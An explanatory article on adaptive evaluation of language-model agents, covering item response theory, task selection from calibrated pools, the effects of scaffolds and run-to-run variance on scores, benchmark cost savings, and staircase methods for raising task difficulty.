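# Adaptive evaluation of language-model agents

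## What makes an evaluation adaptive?

An evaluation of language-model agents is adaptive when an agent's earlier results help decide what it is given next. An agent here is a language model connected to software that lets it act over many steps, such as opening a page, filling in a form or running a command, and look at the result before continuing. The usual test gives every agent the same tasks and reports the share each one completes. An adaptive evaluation may instead give the agent a harder task after a success, give it a task designed to find the cause of a failure, or return it to the point where a run went wrong.

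Adaptive evaluation comes from tests designed for people. Since the 1970s, some computer-based exams have given harder questions after right answers and easier ones after wrong answers. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point to exams such as the GRE that use this method and argue that tests of AI systems should adopt it. One reason they give is efficiency, since a system that keeps failing hard questions does not need to be given even harder ones.

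### The parts of a test

*SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 106 tasks built on 23 real business applications. In one task, the agent must reimburse an employee's expenses. It has to approve the claim in a personnel system, enter a vendor, a bill and a payment in an accounting program, and log the finished job in a customer database. A task is a goal together with a starting state and conditions for success. Shi and colleagues reset the applications to the same starting state before every run.

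In one of their runs, the model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and the scaffold was browser-use. A scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model: the prompts, the tools, the memory and the loop that runs it. Browser-use shows the model the current page, carries out the action the model chooses and shows it the result. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that testing an agent means testing the scaffold and model together. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) defines an agent as a model paired with a scaffold.

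The run took 210 steps. Its trajectory, the full record of the agent's steps and observations, ends with a statement that the bill is dated 20 March 2026, but the bill was actually dated 19 March. The verifier, the check that decides whether an agent has completed a task, caught the error because it uses the records left in the applications and ignores the agent's closing message. It awarded 16 of 20 points, and the task counted as unresolved. Verifiers for office work commonly check the finished product in this way. The one in *OS-Omni* (2026) opens the saved spreadsheet and compares cells and formulas, regardless of which clicks produced them. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) checks the whole final workspace, so it detects when an agent writes a plausible summary but never updates the workbook.

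A fixed bank is a set of such tasks, chosen in advance and given in full to every agent. Two examples are the tasks in SaaS-Bench and the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks and that every agent attempts each one five times.

### Four decisions

An adaptive evaluation adds an examiner that uses earlier results to decide what comes next. The examiner may be a formula, a program, another language model or a person. It can control which existing task the agent receives, how hard the task is, what new task is written, and where a failed run resumes.

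Choosing among existing tasks is the decision closest to human examinations. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) applies it to SWE-bench Verified, a bank of 500 software repairs. After each result a program revises its estimate of the agent's ability, and then picks the task on which the agent's predicted chance of success lies nearest to one half. (Ability and difficulty are here two numbers, one for the agent and one for the task, from which a statistical model predicts that chance.)

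An examiner can also adjust the difficulty of the tasks. In *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents*, Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026) grade desktop tasks from 0 to 5 on each of seven demands, including the number of objects to handle and how exact the entered values must be. Their system uses probes, which are tasks meant to answer one question about an agent. It follows a clean pass with a more demanding probe and a clean failure with a less demanding one. If the result is unclear, the system repeats the task, simplifies it or removes whatever made the result unclear.

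A new task may differ from earlier ones in content as well as difficulty. In *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (2025), an examiner model receives another model's right and wrong answers and its written reasoning, then writes new questions based on the pattern it finds. The paper tested language models on answering questions, but an examiner of agents could do the same. In practice, choosing a task's content is hard to separate from choosing its difficulty, since Wang and colleagues' system has to write a new task whenever it needs a harder one.

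Question answering has no real counterpart to choosing a restart point. At step 124 of the expense run, the agent noticed the wrong date and opened the form to correct it. By step 165, it had marked the bill as complete without checking the date again. Shi and colleagues found this by reading the trajectory afterwards. If they had saved a checkpoint (a state of the agent and applications from which a run can resume) at step 124, they could have restarted there several times, with and without an instruction to re-read the date, and counted how often the date ended up correct.

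### One agent, two records

Suppose an agent processes expense claims that differ mainly in their number of lines. A fixed bank holds ten claims: four with one line, three with three lines, two with six and one with twelve. The agent completes the seven shortest claims and one of the six-line claims but fails the other two, so its pass rate is 80%.

That figure refers to known tasks. Another agent's figure on the same ten tasks is directly comparable, and the evaluator can run a later version of this agent on the same bank. But the evaluator cannot tell whether the agent can handle an eight-line claim, or why it failed one six-line claim and completed the other. The failed claim may have contained a foreign currency, or the agent may have been unlucky.

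Now let an examiner choose ten runs for the same agent, one after another.

| Run | What the agent receives | Reason for the choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three-line claim from the bank | A moderate start | Pass |
| 2 | Six-line claim from the bank | Run 1 passed | Pass |
| 3 | Twelve-line claim from the bank | Run 2 passed | Fail |
| 4 | Nine-line version | Halfway between 6 and 12 | Fail |
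| 5 | Seven-line version | Between 6 and 9 | Pass |
| 6 | Eight-line version | Between 7 and 9 | Fail |
| 7 | The same eight-line claim | Does the failure repeat? | Pass |
| 8 | The same eight-line claim | Runs 6 and 7 disagree | Fail |
| 9 | New eight-line claim that fits on one screen | Runs 6 and 8 both lost the line below the screen's edge | Pass |
| 10 | Run 8, resumed before the agent saved the bill, with one scroll down the page added | The same suspicion, tried on the failed run | Pass |

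The pass rate is now 60%, even though the agent has not changed. The examiner kept choosing claims that the agent could barely manage, and that alone pulls the rate towards the middle. A second agent able to handle thirty lines would reach harder claims before it began to fail, and could easily finish with 60% too.

The agent's capability boundary, the level of a stated demand at which it goes from mostly succeeding to mostly failing, seems to be at about eight lines, and lines out of view seem to cause the failures. Neither finding is secure yet. The pass at seven lines is a single run. The agent also completed one of the three ordinary eight-line runs, and if its true chance of success there is one in three, it would pass both runs 9 and 10 by luck about one time in nine.

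The meaning of a pass rate shifts as the tasks change. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, Kimi-K2.6 fully passed 41% of the tasks in the first round of newly written tasks and 19% in the fourth, because the tasks had become harder while the model stayed the same. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) describes a related effect among ordinary users, who change what they attempt next based on what a model has just produced. Replacing the model therefore also changes the tasks included in the average. Raw pass rates from such sequences need statistical correction before they are compared.

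### Three aims

Evaluators adapt tests for different purposes, and a rule that suits one purpose can waste runs on another. The most modest purpose is to estimate the score on a full question bank with fewer runs. She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, studied this for a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users, using 574 past runs of its benchmark. Choosing 200 questions adaptively, 38.5% of a full run, reproduced the full score with an average error of 1.03 percentage points, the best result among the methods they compared. But the team deployed fixed subsets spread across difficulty levels, because these were simpler to operate. A well-chosen fixed subset may therefore be enough when evaluators only want to estimate the full score with fewer runs.

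To find the boundary where success turns into failure, an evaluation needs tasks close to it and few others. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes a method, designed for language models rather than agents, that starts with a pool of questions whose difficulty is known from other models' results. If no questions remain near the new model's boundary, the method generates more and tests them on the earlier models to place them on the same scale. Agents are harder to evaluate this way because a long task makes many demands at once. Wang and colleagues therefore prefer a slightly easier task with one clear demand to a harder one that an agent could fail for several reasons.

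To explain a failure, an evaluation has to repeat the same task with one thing changed, run both versions several times, and sometimes include easy tasks that the other two purposes would skip. It also has to assume that the failure wasn't due to chance. *LivingArena* (2026) provides evidence on this from games in which language models question one another. After a wrong answer, the next question stayed in the same domain 20.2% of the time, compared with 4.0% after a right answer. When a questioner returned in later games to a domain where the other model had failed, that model failed 31.4% of the new questions, compared with 7.1% in control domains, so a first failure often marked a lasting weakness. These results don't show what caused the weaknesses, and none of the games involved long tasks.

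From run 7 of the invented sequence, the choice of run depends on the examiner's purpose. An examiner who wanted a score from few runs would have tried the eight-line claim once and moved to another kind of work. One looking for the boundary could have stopped after run 8, or spent the remaining runs on more repeats at seven and eight lines. Only an examiner who wanted to know why the agent fails would have had a reason to do runs 9 and 10.

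### Interactive tests and refreshed benchmarks

A test isn't adaptive just because the agent's surroundings react to it. In SaaS-Bench, a wrong click leads to a different page, and most tasks run to more than a hundred steps, but the next task is the same whatever the agent does in the current one. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls a test interactive when the agent engages with users and static when it responds to fixed inputs, a distinction that is independent of whether the test is adaptive. In some tests, a second model plays a customer whose replies depend on what the agent writes, so the conversation varies from run to run, but the goal stays the same. Making a tool fail on purpose doesn't make a test adaptive either, if the evaluators fixed the moment of the fault beforehand.

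An evaluation is usually adaptive if the examiner would have given the agent a different task, level or starting point next if the agent had failed where it succeeded. Otherwise, the evaluation is not adaptive, though it may be interactive.

Periodic refreshing fails the same test for another reason. EvoCodeBench, as Wang and colleagues describe it, adds new programming tasks at intervals, which need not depend on any agent's results. One mode of Wang and colleagues' own system falls between the types. It writes new tasks from the runs of three agents, then gives the same 100 tasks to five agents, including two whose runs were not used. Within a round the tasks are a fixed bank, so scores are comparable, but from round to round they adapt to a group of agents. In its other mode, the system writes probes for a single agent, so if one agent scores lower than another, its probes may only have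 been harder.

### Why agents are a harder case

A question-answering test needs one response per question, but agent tasks can require hundreds. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) reports that its long command-line tasks take an average of 262.5 model calls, 94.3 minutes and about $48.40 each. Running the whole benchmark once costs between about $285 and $30,581, depending on the model, so choosing tasks well can save a lot of money. However, adaptive evaluation can take longer, because the evaluator must wait for each result before choosing the next task, whereas the tasks in a fixed set can all run at once. Ten tasks of average length would take nearly sixteen hours to run one after another.

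Outcomes also vary when an agent repeats a task under the same conditions. On the expense task, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10 in three runs from the same starting state. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified and found that one agent's pass rate could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run an evaluator reported. The variation persisted at the setting that should in theory make a model's output repeatable, and runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated one coding agent's test five times. The agent passed 15 of the 32 test points every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16.

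A lucky pass slightly raises the average in a fixed bank, but in an adaptive sequence it also changes which tests follow. In the invented example, a lucky pass in run 3 would have moved the examiner towards twenty lines. The obvious remedy is to repeat the runs, but this can take many repetitions. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues' analysis implies about nine runs to detect a gain of two percentage points and about 36 to detect a gain of one.

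The scaffold can also change an agent's score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 reached 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, another bank of software tasks, under one scaffold and 55.4% under another. The effect is not always so large. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), where agents organise scattered information, the average effect of a scaffold was between -0.7 and +0.6 points, while the models' averages spanned 27.2 points. Most scaffold effects there were comparable to the differences between identical runs. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) finds effects in particular pairings of scaffold and model, and the model determines whether a scaffold helps or hurts. The scaffold OpenCode trailed two rivals by 8 to 9 points with one model, but led one of them by 14 points with another model on a different set of tasks. The benchmark also affects how similarly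 models rank under different scaffolds. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates the agreement between rankings at 0.151 to 0.852 across benchmarks, although the lowest figure is very uncertain.

A task's difficulty, estimated from agents with one scaffold, may therefore be wrong for an agent with another. A boundary also describes the model and scaffold together, rather than the model alone. If the scaffold passed the full text of each page to the model, including the part below the screen's edge, the invented agent might complete eight-line claims with no change to the model.

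## How does a test choose its next task from an existing pool, and what does that save?

Computerized adaptive testing gives each test-taker the questions that reveal the most about their level. Its developers designed it for people, and *Agent psychometrics* credits the method to a 1968 paper by Frederic Lord on "tailored testing". It uses item response theory, a family of statistical models that predict how likely a given test-taker is to succeed on a given question. These predictions account for each question's difficulty, so an evaluator can use them to compare agents that attempted different tasks.

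### From one result to the next task

Before testing a new agent, evaluators calibrate the pool by estimating each task's difficulty from the results of agents that have already attempted it. The new agent starts with a provisional ability estimate, often the average of the earlier agents. A short program then picks the task whose result should reveal most about an agent of that ability, runs it, revises the estimate and repeats. It stops after a fixed number of tasks or once the estimate looks precise enough, a threshold that takes some care to set.

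The simplest item response model carries the name of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty β on the same scale, and predicts

P(success) = σ(θ − β), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. If its ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, the chance is 73%, and at two units it is 88%. The scale has no natural zero, so evaluators often set zero at the average agent's ability.

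Fisher information measures how much a task's result should narrow the estimate of the agent's ability. Under the Rasch model it equals p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance of success. It peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5 and drops to 0.09 when p is 0.9, because a likely pass barely changes the estimate and a failure, which would change it a lot, is rare. Information from separate tasks adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total.

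For example, a pool might contain three tasks with difficulties −1, 0 and 1.5. Before the test, the evaluator assumes that the agent comes from a population whose abilities are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This assumption, called the prior, makes the starting estimate of the agent's ability 0.

| Difficulty | Chance of success at θ = 0 | Information | Chance of success at θ = 0.40 | Information |
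|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 0.80 | 0.159 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | already attempted | – |
| 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.149 | 0.25 | 0.187 |

The examiner picks the task with difficulty 0, and the agent passes. The new estimate, θ, is the ability that best fits the prior and the result together. With this prior, θ equals the sum, over all attempted tasks, of the result (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure) minus the chance of success predicted at θ. After this one pass, θ = 1 − σ(θ), so θ is about 0.40.

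At that ability, the hardest task is more informative than the easiest, so the test gives it next. The agent fails, and the estimate falls to about 0.23, where the sum is (1 − 0.556) + (0 − 0.218). A pass would have raised the estimate to about 0.92. The failure changes the estimate less than a pass would have because the agent had only a 25% chance of passing.

After two results, the estimate of the agent's ability is still very uncertain, since its standard deviation has fallen only from 1 to about 0.84. Reducing it to 0.3 would take at least 41 tasks, even if every task's difficulty matched the agent's ability exactly, because no task can provide more than 0.25 units of information.

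### Tasks differ in more than difficulty

The Rasch model assumes that all tasks separate strong agents from weak ones equally well, but in practice some do it poorly. If a task's verifier often rejects correct work, for example, strong agents fail nearly as often as weak ones, so the result reveals little about an agent's ability. The two-parameter model therefore gives each task a discrimination a as well as a difficulty β, and predicts P(success) = σ(a(θ − β)) for an agent of ability θ. When a is high, the chance of success rises steeply as ability passes the task's difficulty.

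*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) uses this model to choose questions for language models. A task's information becomes a²p(1 − p), where a is its discrimination and p is the agent's chance of passing. A task with a = 2 can therefore supply 1 unit of information, compared with 0.25 for a Rasch task. With such tasks, the earlier example would need 11 tasks instead of 41. High discrimination can also outweigh a good match in difficulty. A task with a = 2 that the agent has a 90% chance of passing supplies 0.36 units, more than a perfectly matched task with a = 1.

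Even a weak model sometimes gets a multiple-choice question right by guessing. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this in its ATLAS system by adding a third number, c, which sets a minimum chance of success.

All these versions give an agent a single ability score. Multidimensional models give it a score for each of several abilities, and give each task a separate discrimination for each ability. In the version that She and Lin used for Meta's data-analysis agent, P(success) = σ(α·θ − β), where θ is now a list of ability scores and α a list of discriminations.

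When a test measures several abilities, the examiner needs a rule for weighing information about one against information about another. Suppose past tasks have given four units of information about an agent's skill at querying databases and one unit about its skill at drawing charts. Two tasks remain, one for each skill, and the agent has an even chance of passing either, so each would add 0.25 units about its skill. D-optimal selection picks the task that most increases the determinant of the information matrix, which for two separate skills is the product of the two amounts. The query task would raise the product from 4 to 4.25 and the chart task would raise it to 5, so the examiner chooses the chart task. When tasks draw on several abilities at once, the examiner picks the task with the largest p(1 − p)αᵀI⁻¹α, where p is the agent's chance of passing, α is a vector of how strongly the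 task depends on each ability, and I is the information matrix so far.

Statistical models that measure several abilities need more calibration data than those that measure one. Hofmann and colleagues got worse results on their benchmarks with several abilities than with a single one. An earlier method, TinyBenchmarks, estimates up to 15 abilities from the results of only 395 language models. Li and colleagues tested it on five benchmarks and found that its predictions fitted the data badly on all of them. For Meta's agent, however, using several abilities worked much better than using one.

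### What careful selection gains on question answering

The largest trials of adaptive testing for language models are in question answering, where calibration data are plentiful. Hofmann and colleagues calibrated six benchmarks on 102 models. They then followed six other models through training, testing between 61 and 94 saved versions of each. One of their measures was how well a model's standing on one benchmark predicted its rank on another benchmark of the same capability.

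Scoring ten random questions per benchmark by the share of correct answers gave predicted ranks that were off by 20.0 places on average. Estimating ability from the same kind of random sample reduced the error to 14.1 places, and choosing the questions adaptively reduced it to 10.1. At 500 questions, the errors were 9.1, 8.4 and 8.3 places respectively, so choosing questions adaptively made little difference.

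Adaptive selection still made scores more stable when the test used many questions. A model's measured performance should rise fairly smoothly during training, but with few questions it jumps up and down from one saved version to the next. Hofmann and colleagues divided the total size of those jumps by the overall change during training. At 500 questions, the ratio was 10.2 for random questions scored by accuracy, 10.9 for random questions scored as abilities, and 4.9 for adaptive selection. An evaluator who wants to know whether the latest change to a model helped would therefore benefit from adaptive selection even when using hundreds of questions.

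Adaptive selection also avoided mislabelled questions, even though the program had no data on which labels were wrong. In samples of 100 questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, random selection included 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.01 for adaptive selection. Many mislabelled questions have low discrimination, and a question's information depends on the square of its discrimination, so they rarely rank near the top.

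ATLAS draws on a much larger collection of more than 3,000 models. On HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the likely continuation of an everyday scene, it needed an average of 41 of the 5,600 questions. Its ability estimates differed from those based on the whole bank by 0.157 on average, compared with 0.240 for 100 random questions. When Li and colleagues converted the abilities back into percentage scores, the advantage was small, with an average error of 2.0 percentage points against 2.4. On TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, ATLAS used 48 questions instead of 100 but did not predict the score any better, with an error of 2.3 points against 2.1 for the random questions.

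An ability scale can separate models with equal scores. Li and colleagues describe two models that both answered 83.3% of a benchmark correctly but received abilities of 1.2 and 0.6. The higher-rated model did better on hard questions, which discriminated more sharply. A Rasch model would have given both the same ability, because its estimate depends only on which questions a test-taker attempts and how many it passes. Whether the extra distinction is meaningful depends on how well the calibration describes the questions, but two findings support the distinction. When Li and colleagues split benchmarks at random, ability rankings from the two halves agreed slightly better than accuracy rankings did. Model rankings on a school mathematics test and a related test had a correlation of 0.738 when based on ability and 0.504 when based on accuracy.

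Calibration also becomes less accurate as new models appear. On the science benchmark ARC, Li and colleagues used models released before May 2024 to set the difficulties and then tested later ones. With the strictest stopping rule, the average error in estimated ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split old and new models at random. Withholding the whole Mixtral family raised the error only to 0.091.

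### A better starting guess for agents

Pools of agent tasks are far smaller, usually dozens or hundreds of tasks instead of thousands, and fewer agents have attempted them. Different leaderboards also seldom contain the same pairings of model and scaffold. *Agent psychometrics* makes more of the available data by splitting the agent's ability in two:

P(success) = σ(θ_model + θ_scaffold − β).

The same models and scaffolds appear on many leaderboards even when the pairings differ, so this sum can place several leaderboards on one scale. It also predicts the ability of an untested pairing, as long as the model and the scaffold have each appeared in other pairings.

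The paper scored these predictions by how often a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted chance than a randomly chosen failure. For new pairings on SWE-bench Verified, the bank of 500 software repairs, this happened 93.0% of the time. The figure was 85.2% for a baseline that used only each task's pass rate among other agents, and 94.9% for a model with access to all the results. Figures for Terminal-Bench 2.0 were similar.

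A predicted ability can serve as the starting estimate in an adaptive test. The paper reports an experiment with 30 new pairings on SWE-bench Verified that compared three procedures. The first drew tasks at random and started with a vague prior. The second started with the same prior but chose the most informative tasks. The third also chose the most informative tasks but started from the predicted ability. Each procedure's estimate was compared with the ability that the agent would have received from the full bank.

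Before the new agent had attempted any tasks, its predicted ability was off by 0.79 on average. Random selection needed about ten tasks to match that accuracy. The advantage over random selection then shrank, and by roughly 40 tasks the three procedures were about equally accurate. Forty tasks are 8% of the bank and would cost about $28 to $40 at typical prices, compared with the paper's figure of $350 to $500 for an average full run. Most of that saving comes from running fewer tasks, and an evaluator who can afford 40 loses little by choosing them at random.

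A 40-task test can still misrank agents of similar ability. Under the Rasch model, 40 tasks supply at most ten units of information, so the standard error for each agent is at least about 0.32 if the starting guess is left out. The test would therefore rank two agents whose true abilities differ by 0.3 in the wrong order at least one time in four.

When no agent has attempted a task, its difficulty is unknown. *Agent psychometrics* estimates the difficulty by combining a language model's grades of the task on 15 features, such as how much specialist knowledge it requires, with a numerical summary of the task's text. Both use the problem statement and the reference solution, and the grading model also receives the tests and the surrounding code.

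For unseen tasks within SWE-bench Verified, this raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 71.8% to 84.1%. When all of SWE-bench Pro was unseen, the best version reached only 69.6%, while a model fitted to actual results reached 91.3%. Predicted difficulties can therefore help fill gaps in a familiar task bank, but on an unfamiliar one they are too rough to direct an adaptive test with much confidence, so evaluators still need to run some agents on it first.

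### Predicting the full score

Evaluators usually estimate an agent's score on the whole bank from an adaptive test by filling in the missing results. The method used by She and Lin adds the number of actual passes to the predicted chances of success on all the skipped questions, then divides by the number of questions in the bank. In the three-task example, the agent passed one task, failed one and has a 77% chance of passing the third. Its estimated full score is (1 + 0 + 0.77)/3, or 59%, compared with 50% on the tasks it attempted.

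Meta's benchmark has 519 questions, and each full run takes about three hours. Of the 574 past runs, She and Lin used the 287 from the first 28 days for calibration and the 287 from the next 24 days for testing. The table gives the average difference, in percentage points, between each estimate and the full-run score.

| Questions used | Random | Fixed subset | Adaptive, one ability | Adaptive, several abilities |
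|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.22 | 5.51 | 9.79 | 3.90 |
| 50 | 4.41 | 3.28 | 6.46 | 2.81 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 2.92 | 1.97 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.37 | 1.03 |
| 300 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

The fixed subset would have needed 250 to 300 questions, and random selection 300 to 350, to match the adaptive version with several abilities at 200 questions.

When the statistical model assumed a single ability, adaptive testing was worse than random selection at every test length up to 75 questions. A likely reason is that questions of similar difficulty can all test the same skill, and selection based on a single ability does nothing to vary the skills tested. D-optimal selection does vary them, because it favours questions about abilities that the test has barely covered. An adaptive test can therefore be worse than random selection if its statistical model is too simple for the agent's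 work.

Reusing old results was even worse. She and Lin tried skipping questions that were nearly always passed or nearly always failed in the previous week and filling in the usual result. This method had an error of 1.54 points when it ran 69.1% of the questions, while adaptive testing with one ability had an error of 0.60 points when it ran a slightly smaller share of the questions.

Even so, the team deployed fixed subsets of 100, 200, 300 and 400 questions. To build the 200-question subset, the team sorted the whole bank by Rasch difficulty, divided the bank into 200 groups of nearly equal size and took the question closest to the middle of each group. Every later run uses the same questions.

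The reasons for using a fixed subset were practical. An adaptive test would have required an evaluation system built for parallel runs to work in sequence, store a separate state for each run and update the ability estimates along the way. With a fixed subset, developers know the workload in advance and can see which questions a new version of the agent fails that the old version passed. An adaptive test may give the two versions different questions, so part of that comparison would be missing.

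The team gave up little accuracy by using a fixed subset. At 200 questions, the difference between that subset and the best adaptive test was 0.37 points. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs of one agent differed by several times as much. If Meta's benchmark varies to a similar degree, random variation in the full score is larger than the gain from adaptive selection.

The fixed subset also worked for other systems. She and Lin applied it without recalibration to 299 runs from five more agent families with different frameworks, tools and models. At 200 questions, the average error was 1.47 points, close to the 1.40 for the original agent and below the 1.86 from random selection. The benefit varied by family, and for one the 100-question subset did worse than a random sample. Calibrating on just 14 runs from a single day produced a 200-question subset with an error of 1.41 points.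 They suggest this was enough because the agent was mature and changed little from day to day, and they advise recalibrating after any major change to its models, prompts or tools. They did not test whether the adaptive version transfers to other agents.

### When the scaffold changes

A new scaffold can make a calibration inaccurate because it may make some tasks easier but not others. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a common platform for running agent benchmarks, includes several scaffolds that each suit one kind of work. SWE-Agent gives a model a special command interface for editing code, and CORE-Agent has prompts for reproducing published research.

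*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* studied how well past results predict those of agents with a new scaffold, using data from eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. It proposes shortening a benchmark by running a new agent only on tasks that 30% to 70% of past attempts completed. The idea comes from Fisher information, since a pass rate of 30% or 70% still gives p(1 − p) = 0.21, not far below the maximum of 0.25. The filter isn't adaptive, because it depends on earlier agents' results and a new agent receives the same tasks however it performs.

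The filter removed between 44% and 70% of the tasks. It cut Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 89 tasks to 39, and Online Mind2Web, a set of tasks on live websites, from 300 to 95. At the median cost, this saves about $189 per agent on Online Mind2Web. It saved about $10 on an airline customer service benchmark, which was already cheap to run.

To test the effect of a new scaffold, the paper held out all agents built on one scaffold, chose tasks using the other agents' results, and then used those tasks to predict the held-out agents' full scores. It judged the predictions by rank correlation and R². Rank correlation is 1 when the predicted order of agents matches the true order. R² is 1 when the predicted scores are exact, and negative when they are worse than giving every agent the average score.

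With the best selection method for each benchmark, rank correlation averaged 0.95 when one agent at a time was held out and 0.92 when a whole scaffold was held out, while R² fell from 0.90 to 0.65. On Mind2Web, R² was negative under a new scaffold, although rank correlation stayed above 0.90. The mid-range filter alone had an average rank correlation of 0.93 under a new scaffold on the six benchmarks where it could be tested.

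An invented example shows how a short test can rank agents correctly even when its score predictions are wrong. Suppose three agents complete 30%, 50% and 70% of the mid-range tasks, and past agents with those results completed about the same share of the full bank. A new scaffold then adds a tool for reading very large files, which lets all three agents complete a group of hard tasks that the filter left out. This adds ten points to each agent's full score, so every prediction is ten points too low, but the order is still right. It would still be right if the gains were unequal, as long as no agent overtook another. Predicting scores requires the old relation between the short test and the full bank to hold exactly, but predicting the order only requires agents that do better on the short test to do better on the full bank too.

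The ranking of models can change when a scaffold helps one model and hurts another, as OpenCode did in *What Does a Harness Buy?* The additive formula in *Agent psychometrics* cannot represent this, because it assumes that a scaffold adds the same amount to every model's ability. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the formula still predicted results about as well as a statistical model that gave each pairing of model and scaffold its own ability. *Agent psychometrics* warns that this may change as companies train models together with their own scaffolds.

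The evidence on new scaffolds is also thin, because 23 of the 33 scaffolds come from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and the other benchmarks have only two each. Setting one scaffold aside on those benchmarks means choosing tasks using agents that share one scaffold and testing agents that share the other. On USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, all but one of the agents shared a scaffold, so the test was impossible. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* had the same shortage of scaffolds and reports very wide uncertainty about how USACO results would carry over to others.

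On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the data are richest, the filter and random samples of the same size both had an average rank correlation of 0.980. The filter did better than random sampling on smaller or noisier data sets, such as Mind2Web, where it averaged 0.921 and random samples averaged 0.808. It also protects against an unlucky draw, since the worst random sample for Mind2Web had a correlation of only 0.543.

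Much of the benefit seems to come from dropping the hardest tasks. Choosing the easiest tasks worked nearly as well as the filter, with an average rank correlation of 0.894 compared with 0.910, and the two methods chose almost the same tasks on half of the benchmarks. Choosing the hardest tasks gave a correlation of only 0.638. When nearly every agent fails a task, the few passes may be due more to luck than to ability.

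Before the filter can choose tasks, five to ten agents must attempt the full benchmark, and about fifteen give more stable results. The paper recommends publishing only rankings from the shortened test and checking them with an occasional full run. If agents suddenly improve, the chosen tasks can be too easy for the new ones, and evaluators then have to choose again. The filter also needs enough tasks of medium difficulty. The paper advises against using it on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, because only four of its 65 tasks are in that range.

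### What a calibrated pool leaves out

No method of choosing from a pool can test an agent beyond the tasks in it. If the hardest expense claim in a bank has twelve lines, passing it raises an agent's ability estimate, but the evaluator still has no evidence about a claim with thirty. Hofmann and colleagues point out that selection runs into trouble even before an agent has passed the hardest tasks. Tasks that no calibration agent has solved all receive the same maximum difficulty, because the data can't distinguish them. An agent stronger than all its predecessors soon reaches this group, and the examiner can then no longer use difficulty to choose the next task. New results from strong agents can be used to rank those tasks, but the evaluator has to add new tasks to extend the pool's range.

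Adaptive selection does not fix faulty tasks in the pool. Adaptive testing avoided mislabelled questions in MMLU because their results looked odd across 102 models, but results from a handful of past agents give much weaker evidence of which tasks are faulty. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* describes Harbor-Index, a fixed set of 82 agent tasks whose makers started with more than 6,000 candidates from 54 benchmarks. They filtered the candidates by difficulty and also used automated audits and human reviews to find broken tasks.

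An ability estimate also doesn't show why an agent failed. The Rasch model records only that an agent failed an eight-line claim of a certain difficulty, so the estimate is the same whether the agent overlooked a line below the edge of the screen, misread a currency or lost its connection. Most of these models also reduce each run to a pass or a failure, so the expense run that earned 16 of 20 points in SaaS-Bench would count the same as a run that earned none. *Agent psychometrics* notes, however, that older models from educational testing can handle partial credit.

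Measuring several abilities gives a more detailed profile than measuring one, but the abilities are inferred from patterns in past results and have no names. An evaluator may learn that an agent is weak on the third of five abilities and still have to read the tasks to guess what that ability is. Odd patterns, such as passing hard tasks and failing easy ones, can show that something is wrong but not what. Predictions of a task's difficulty also leave its cause unclear. *Agent psychometrics* found that a task's tests and reference solution help to predict how hard agents will find it, but notes that its experiments cannot establish whether those features cause the difficulty. It suggests building pairs of tasks that differ in one feature, which means writing tasks that the pool does not contain.

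## How is difficulty raised until an agent fails?

Strong agents are already reaching the hardest tasks in some pools. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates the length of task an agent can complete half the time, where length is the number of hours a skilled person needs. Only five of the 228 tasks in its suite take 16 hours or longer, and METR states in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. One lucky pass on these five tasks raises an agent's pass rate on them by 20 percentage points, and if an agent passes all five, the suite can't measure how much longer a task it could complete.

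To go further, the examiner needs a supply of harder tasks and a rule for when to move up to them.

### Stepping up and down

One such rule, called a staircase, comes from the study of perception. In a hearing test, the examiner plays a quieter tone after each tone the listener hears and a louder one after each tone the listener misses. The volume falls until the listener starts missing tones, then hovers around that level. An examiner could test an agent on expense claims in the same way, adding a line to the claim after each pass and removing one after each failure.

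A staircase only needs each level to be harder than the one below, whereas selection from a calibrated pool needs difficulty estimates from earlier agents.

The stepping rule determines the pass rate at which the staircase settles. If an agent passes with chance p at some level, the simplest rule makes the next task harder with chance p and easier with chance 1 − p, and these chances are equal when p is 0.5. An examiner can instead require two passes in a row before stepping up, while still stepping down after a single failure. The chance of a step up is then p², which equals one half when p is 0.707. If the examiner requires three passes, the chance is p³, which equals one half when p is 0.794.

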